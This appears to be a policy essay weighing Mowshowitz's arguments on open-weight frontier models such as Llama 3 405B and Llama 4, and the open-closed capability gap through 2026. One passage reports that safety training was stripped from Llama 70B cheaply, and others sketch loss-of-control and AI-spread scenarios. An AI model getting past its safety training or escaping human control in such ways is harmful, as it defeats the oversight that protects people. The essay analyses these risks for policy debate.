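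Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had suggested, as Mowshowitz understood the proposal, that society should make sure it isn't vulnerable to whatever the released AIs can do, starting by controlling the largest sources of computing power. Under this plan, some people would certainly set AIs loose, but those AIs wouldn't have enough computing power to do very much.

Mowshowitz thought controlling how people use a released model was much harder than preventing the release. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre that few companies can afford, so a government that wants to stop a release only has to watch those companies. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, so once the weights are out, the government has to worry about everyone who might have a copy. Securing the data centres might not be enough, because an AI could spread its work across many smaller machines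 on a network. Mowshowitz guessed that the authorities would end up monitoring personal computers or even phones.

His guess about phones may be wrong, since a large model might run too slowly on scattered devices to be much of a threat. But he is right that it is easier to watch a few companies than everyone who owns a computer. However, prevention has to work everywhere, because if one capable developer publishes its weights, every country needs the defences anyway. This was already a problem in 2024 and had grown by July 2026, when Mowshowitz described the White House as worried that Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 were better than American ones. Preventing such releases would now require the cooperation of China, or at least of its leading AI companies.

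Critch and Mowshowitz did not disagree much. According to Mowshowitz, Critch had looked forward to the 405B model and praised its release in July 2024, but warned that publishing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible and dangerous.

Mowshowitz disagreed more fundamentally with Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who was less sceptical of open models. He thought her reasoning had a general form: open models may make some problem worse, but withholding them wouldn't solve it, so the problem is no reason to withhold them. He thought the opposite usually follows, because it's more important not to make a problem worse when nobody has a solution.

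Mowshowitz thought anyone could work out many ways to exploit society from public information, but most people don't try because of their morals, the fear of getting caught, or because it never occurs to them and would be a lot of work. A capable AI can suggest the idea and do the work, so it is worth making misuse harder and less obvious even if a determined person will manage it anyway. He allowed an exception when someone can point to a real solution and put it in place. For instance, if careful screening of DNA orders could reliably stop people from making viruses, it would make more sense to require the screening than to restrict every model that knows some biology.

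By July 2026, Mowshowitz was stating his position as "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He still thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk was worthwhile, and admitted that models had needed to be more capable than he had expected before they became dangerous. But he now expected that sufficiently advanced open models would lead either to humans losing control or to governments keeping control by watching everyone, which at worst would mean an authoritarian dystopia. He thought withholding the models would have left people "a lot more free".

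This argument uses Zuckerberg's concern about power against his own position. A government that has just suffered an AI-assisted attack, and can't recall the model, may well decide to monitor its citizens instead. Such monitoring isn't inevitable, since governments tolerate a good deal of crime without watching every computer. It depends on whether the attacks are bad enough that people will accept almost anything to stop them.

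### Would China have the weights anyway?

In July 2024 Zuckerberg added that there was little point in keeping models closed because China would steal them. If so, closing them would delay China only briefly and deprive everyone else of the benefits.

Mowshowitz thought this was an excellent point about how bad AI companies' security was, but a terrible reason to give up on security. He quoted Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher who supported releasing the 405B model but rejected this argument for it. Heim argued that a thief keeps stolen technology secret to exploit it, while a public release gives it to everyone, including dangerous non-state groups. He also thought weights were easier to protect than code or ideas, because they take up hundreds of gigabytes, so copying them is easier to notice and stop.

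Heim's first point defeats Zuckerberg's argument as a general case for release. China may be able to steal the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus, but a small terrorist group probably can't. The argument is better when the danger is a rival government, because if that government will get the model anyway, a release at least lets its neighbours have it too. Even then, the argument depends on theft being almost certain. Mowshowitz added that if nobody could keep any AI secret, this would be a reason to stop dangerous models from being created.

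### Who would hold the restricted models?

Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power is more convincing than his explanation of how openly released AI would protect people. A criminal with the same AI as everyone else faces companies, police forces and governments that have it too. If one government or company has far stronger AI than anyone else, others may be unable to stop it, and it could use the AI to stay in power indefinitely.

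Making the AI reliably obedient wouldn't help, because it would obey whoever was in charge. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made this point in July 2024 in the comments on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would need some central control, so the problem of getting the AI to behave well would become one of getting its controllers to behave well. Patel told Zuckerberg that a balance of power might prove essential for preventing a totalitarian dictatorship. He also described the opposite case, in which openness lets China catch up and win, and thought it best to keep both options open.

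Publishing weights is only a partial remedy, because everyone gets the same model but not the same computing power, and whoever has the most can run the most copies. Zuckerberg's contrast between one institution and everyone also leaves out the options in between. For example, several competing companies can each keep their weights private and sell access to the public, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Power is then less concentrated than in a monopoly, although the companies can still cut people off, and a government might take control of them.

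Mowshowitz said he wanted only some limit on how capable open models could be at a given time, not a world without them. Most people would still have quite good AI. But if the limit is a fixed level of ability, closed models will keep improving, and their lead over open models will grow into the gap Zuckerberg fears. If the limit keeps open models, for example, a year behind the best closed ones, the gap can't grow in the same way, but the open models will eventually become dangerous themselves. Mowshowitz has discussed both kinds of limit without saying how to avoid these problems.

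Mowshowitz hasn't denied that his approach concentrates power. In April 2024 he wrote that people want a level playing field, yet rely on the United States, its allies and certain companies being stronger than their rivals. That may be a fair description of the world today, but it leaves open whether those governments and companies should be trusted with AI far stronger than anyone else's.

Mowshowitz was more explicit in his interview with Cognitive Revolution, where he argued that restricting the strongest AI means a specific group makes the decisions. If everyone has it, nobody is really deciding, and competition pushes people to hand over more and more of civilisation to AIs until humans can no longer compete. He said of the options, "All of them sound terrifying". He thought that people who understood the danger of concentrated power tended to choose against it without noticing that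 they had ruled out every solution to the dangers of everyone having the strongest AI.

This is a fair criticism of Zuckerberg, but Mowshowitz hasn't said who should be in the group, how anyone would choose them, or who could remove them. He has suggested holding developers strictly liable when their AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. This would give developers a good reason to be careful, but it would be difficult to enforce if the developer is the government or has much stronger AI than the government does.

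## How risky did Mowshowitz think Llama 3 was, and what happened?

Mowshowitz put the existential risk from releasing the 8B and 70B models at "essentially epsilon", a mathematical term for a tiny quantity, and called the release a normal business decision. He did not want Meta to withhold Llama 3, and said he cared about the release only because of what it implied for later decisions, starting with the 405B model.

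### His odds for the 405B

Mowshowitz thought it was usually a mistake to ask whether a model is safe, since nothing, including driving, is perfectly safe. He preferred to ask how safe it is, measured in nines, where two nines mean more than 99% safe and three mean more than 99.9%.

Mowshowitz put the risk of releasing the 405B, or another 4-level model (one about as capable as GPT-4), at between 0.1% and 1%, compared with a world where nobody ever published the weights of such a model. But he expected other developers to publish similar models even if Meta didn't. Given those releases, he thought the 405B would add a risk of less than 0.1%.

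If the first risk was 0.5%, at least four fifths of it would have come from other developers anyway. The smaller number is the right one for judging Meta's decision by itself, but every developer can make the same calculation and conclude that its own release adds almost nothing, while together they produce the larger risk. Mowshowitz was at least right to expect other releases. The French company Mistral published its own large model the day after the 405B came out.

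What outcome the percentages refer to is less clear. If Mowshowitz meant human extinction, even a 0.1% risk would mean eight million deaths on average, which is hard to call a small harm. He wrote of "direct safety" and expected only limited nastiness "on the edges", so he may have meant serious harm of any kind. He didn't show a calculation, and the figures are best read as rough guesses.

### Why he worried about Llama 4

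The figures cover only direct danger, meaning harm people do with the model itself. Mowshowitz thought there were limits to what anyone could do with a GPT-4-level model, even with extensive scaffolding.

Mowshowitz was more concerned about indirect danger from how other people would respond to a release. He expected OpenAI and others to do all they could to stay ahead of Meta, perhaps skipping some safety checks, and he expected developers everywhere to use the 405B model to help build better ones. In July 2024 he added that releases like this one, and the rhetoric around them, would make it harder to hold back a later model that really was dangerous. He gave no odds for these indirect dangers, so the odds he did give leave out the risk he considered most important.

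When Llama 2 came out in 2023, Mowshowitz had said that Llama 4 was the one he would be concerned about opening up. He still thought so in April 2024. He expected that Llama 3 would be fine and that Llama 4 probably would be too, but he wasn't confident. People had been using GPT-4 for a year and had a fair idea of what it could do, but nobody had such experience with the next class of models.

### The 405B after its release

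Meta published the 405B's weights in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company rated it on par with GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. Mowshowitz found it weaker than two newer closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that it was only 71 days behind closed models, measured from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score to the day its weights came out.

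Mowshowitz's view of the direct risk hardly changed. He now called the model "99%+" likely to be safe enough, and thought the release was good for the world unless one cared a great deal about America's lead in AI. He expected developers to use it mainly to train other models. He thought spammers and phishers would also want AI, but doubted they would pay to run such a large model when a smaller one was nearly as good.

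Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI, was more worried. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quoted, Ladish said Palisade had removed the safety training from the 70B model in minutes, for 50 cents. Most of the real attacks he had seen used GPT-4, since attackers usually want the best model available. But he thought the 405B might be the first open model that attackers would prefer, and noted that Meta couldn't shut down a copy being used maliciously.

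The 405B model has led to no catastrophe in more than two years. Mowshowitz predicted this, but it is weak evidence that his odds were right, because there would probably have been no catastrophe even if the risk had been 10%.

Smaller harms are hard to count. OpenAI can search its records for customers who use its models to commit crimes. Meta has no such records for copies of Llama that run on other people's computers, so Llama could have contributed to many frauds without anyone knowing.

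### Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) describes two of them, Maverick and Scout. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion at a time, and Scout is smaller. Meta used Behemoth, an unreleased model with 2 trillion weights, to train both.

By Mowshowitz's account, Zuckerberg boasted in July 2024 that Llama 4 would be the best model, then backed off and said it was too early to know. Llama 4 was poorly received. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. The Interconnects post *Llama 4* pointed out that the score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta hadn't released.

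In his second interview with Patel, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is a fair warning about leaderboards, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised a model that people couldn't download. Lockwood wrote in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

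Mowshowitz worried about a model well beyond GPT-4 whose abilities nobody yet understood, and he expected Meta to have one by Llama 4. Instead, Meta fell behind, and other companies released the strong open models. Llama 4 therefore never really tested his worry, which also seems to have been somewhat early, as he conceded in 2026.

### Getting more out of old weights

A serious objection to judging a release by what the model can do at the time is that people may later find ways to make it more capable. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. Fine-tuning a model on them teaches it to think at length before it answers. Anyone could now do this very cheaply to the 405B, which nobody could have done when Meta released it seven months earlier.

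It made little practical difference in this case, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already published R1, a reasoning model that was much cheaper to run. Without R1, an upgraded 405B might have become the best open reasoning model. The next such discovery could apply to a more dangerous model.

Mowshowitz partly allowed for this, since he considered scaffolding and wanted testers to fine-tune a model before its release. But testers can only use the techniques they know. One suggested solution is to limit open models by the computing power used to train them, which is fixed, rather than by their current abilities.

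A limit on computing power would be a poor substitute. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the 405B. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, against 126 for the original GPT-4. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have blocked the 405B but allowed Kimi K2.5, a much better model. Any such limit would have to keep falling as developers learned to train models more efficiently.

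### Who gained and who lost?

In April 2024 Mowshowitz also forecast who would benefit if Meta released the 405B model. He assumed that no model a full class above GPT-4 would be available yet, and warned that he was predicting the direction of the effects, not their size. He wouldn't have been shocked if most people had been indifferent to the release.

Mowshowitz thought the release would most benefit China, America's other rivals, and non-state groups, all of which would suddenly have a model close to the best. Companies could build products on it but would still have to pay for the computers to run it. Scientists would get a cheaper tool, and some people simply wanted full control of a good model.

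Mowshowitz counted OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the losers, and thought smaller AI companies might suffer more. He also thought Llama's licence could hurt big American firms, because they would have to pay Meta and obey the ban on using Llama to train other models, while foreign competitors could ignore both rules.

Even the bad effects had a use, in his view, because they would expose weaknesses while the models were still fairly weak.

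The licence problem mostly went away because Meta dropped the training ban and very large companies now have alternatives to Llama. Epoch lists several strong Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, as open without restrictions.

China has done well, but it isn't clear that it owes much to the 405B. Companies abroad certainly learned from Llama. Zuckerberg told Patel that several around the world had built new models from the design of Llama 2's 70B. But the leading Chinese open models are not just altered copies of the 405B. Alibaba's Qwen3, for instance, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time, whereas the 405B uses all of its weights. Chinese developers may have trained on text that the 405B generated, but outsiders can't easily tell how much this helped.

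According to Raschka, the best open model as of 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so American open models trailed Chinese ones by about three months.

Other measurements of the gap differ somewhat. Epoch found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in June that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

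The true gap may be larger. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference could arise because testers, to keep the questions secret, often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and those companies may run them badly. The comparisons also exclude models that AI companies haven't released, which may be better.

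A gap of three to seven months leaves little time to prepare for a closed model's new capabilities before open models match them, but it is long enough for closed models to sell well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August at more than $65 billion, so Mowshowitz's forecast that Anthropic would lose from the 405B model looks wrong, or at least the loss was small compared with the growth of the market.

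The competition he predicted arrived two years later, mostly from China. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranked closed models in the first four places and open models in the next four, with the best open model costing 60% as much as the top closed one.

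### Would energy slow everyone down?

Zuckerberg told Patel that companies would run short of energy before investing more money stopped being worthwhile. Many data centres used 50 to 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps 150. Nobody had built one that used a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. He thought someone would, but not within a year, because power stations and transmission lines need permits and take many years to build.

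Mowshowitz, as a supporter of early suppression, found this encouraging.

A lack of energy has not obviously slowed AI so far. *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. Zuckerberg could still be right, because companies might have built even more with unlimited power. The same newsletter reported that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply, which implies a shortage, though not necessarily of electricity.

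A bigger problem with Mowshowitz's conclusion is that a government watching only the biggest sites could miss the model it was worried about. Scarce energy makes the very largest training runs easier to control, but Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the computing power.

### Was progress stalling?

In April 2024 people also disagreed about whether AI was still improving quickly. Daniel Jeffries, an AI commentator, suggested that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, would be key evidence. Mowshowitz agreed that people would learn a lot if it was a great success or a great disappointment. But he thought the result could be somewhere in between, and he warned against treating a long wait for GPT-5 as a sign of trouble if OpenAI released smaller improvements in the meantime.

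This was good advice. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on Epoch's index, a large gain of 24 points over the original GPT-4. But it scored only about 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and that difference is well within the margin of error. How big an advance GPT-5 seemed to be therefore depended on which model it was compared with.

Later models were better evidence. GPT-5.5 reached 158 in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 and two other models were ahead of it. Progress had sped up, since the best score rose by at least 16 points in the 14 months after GPT-5, compared with 24 points in the 29 months before it.
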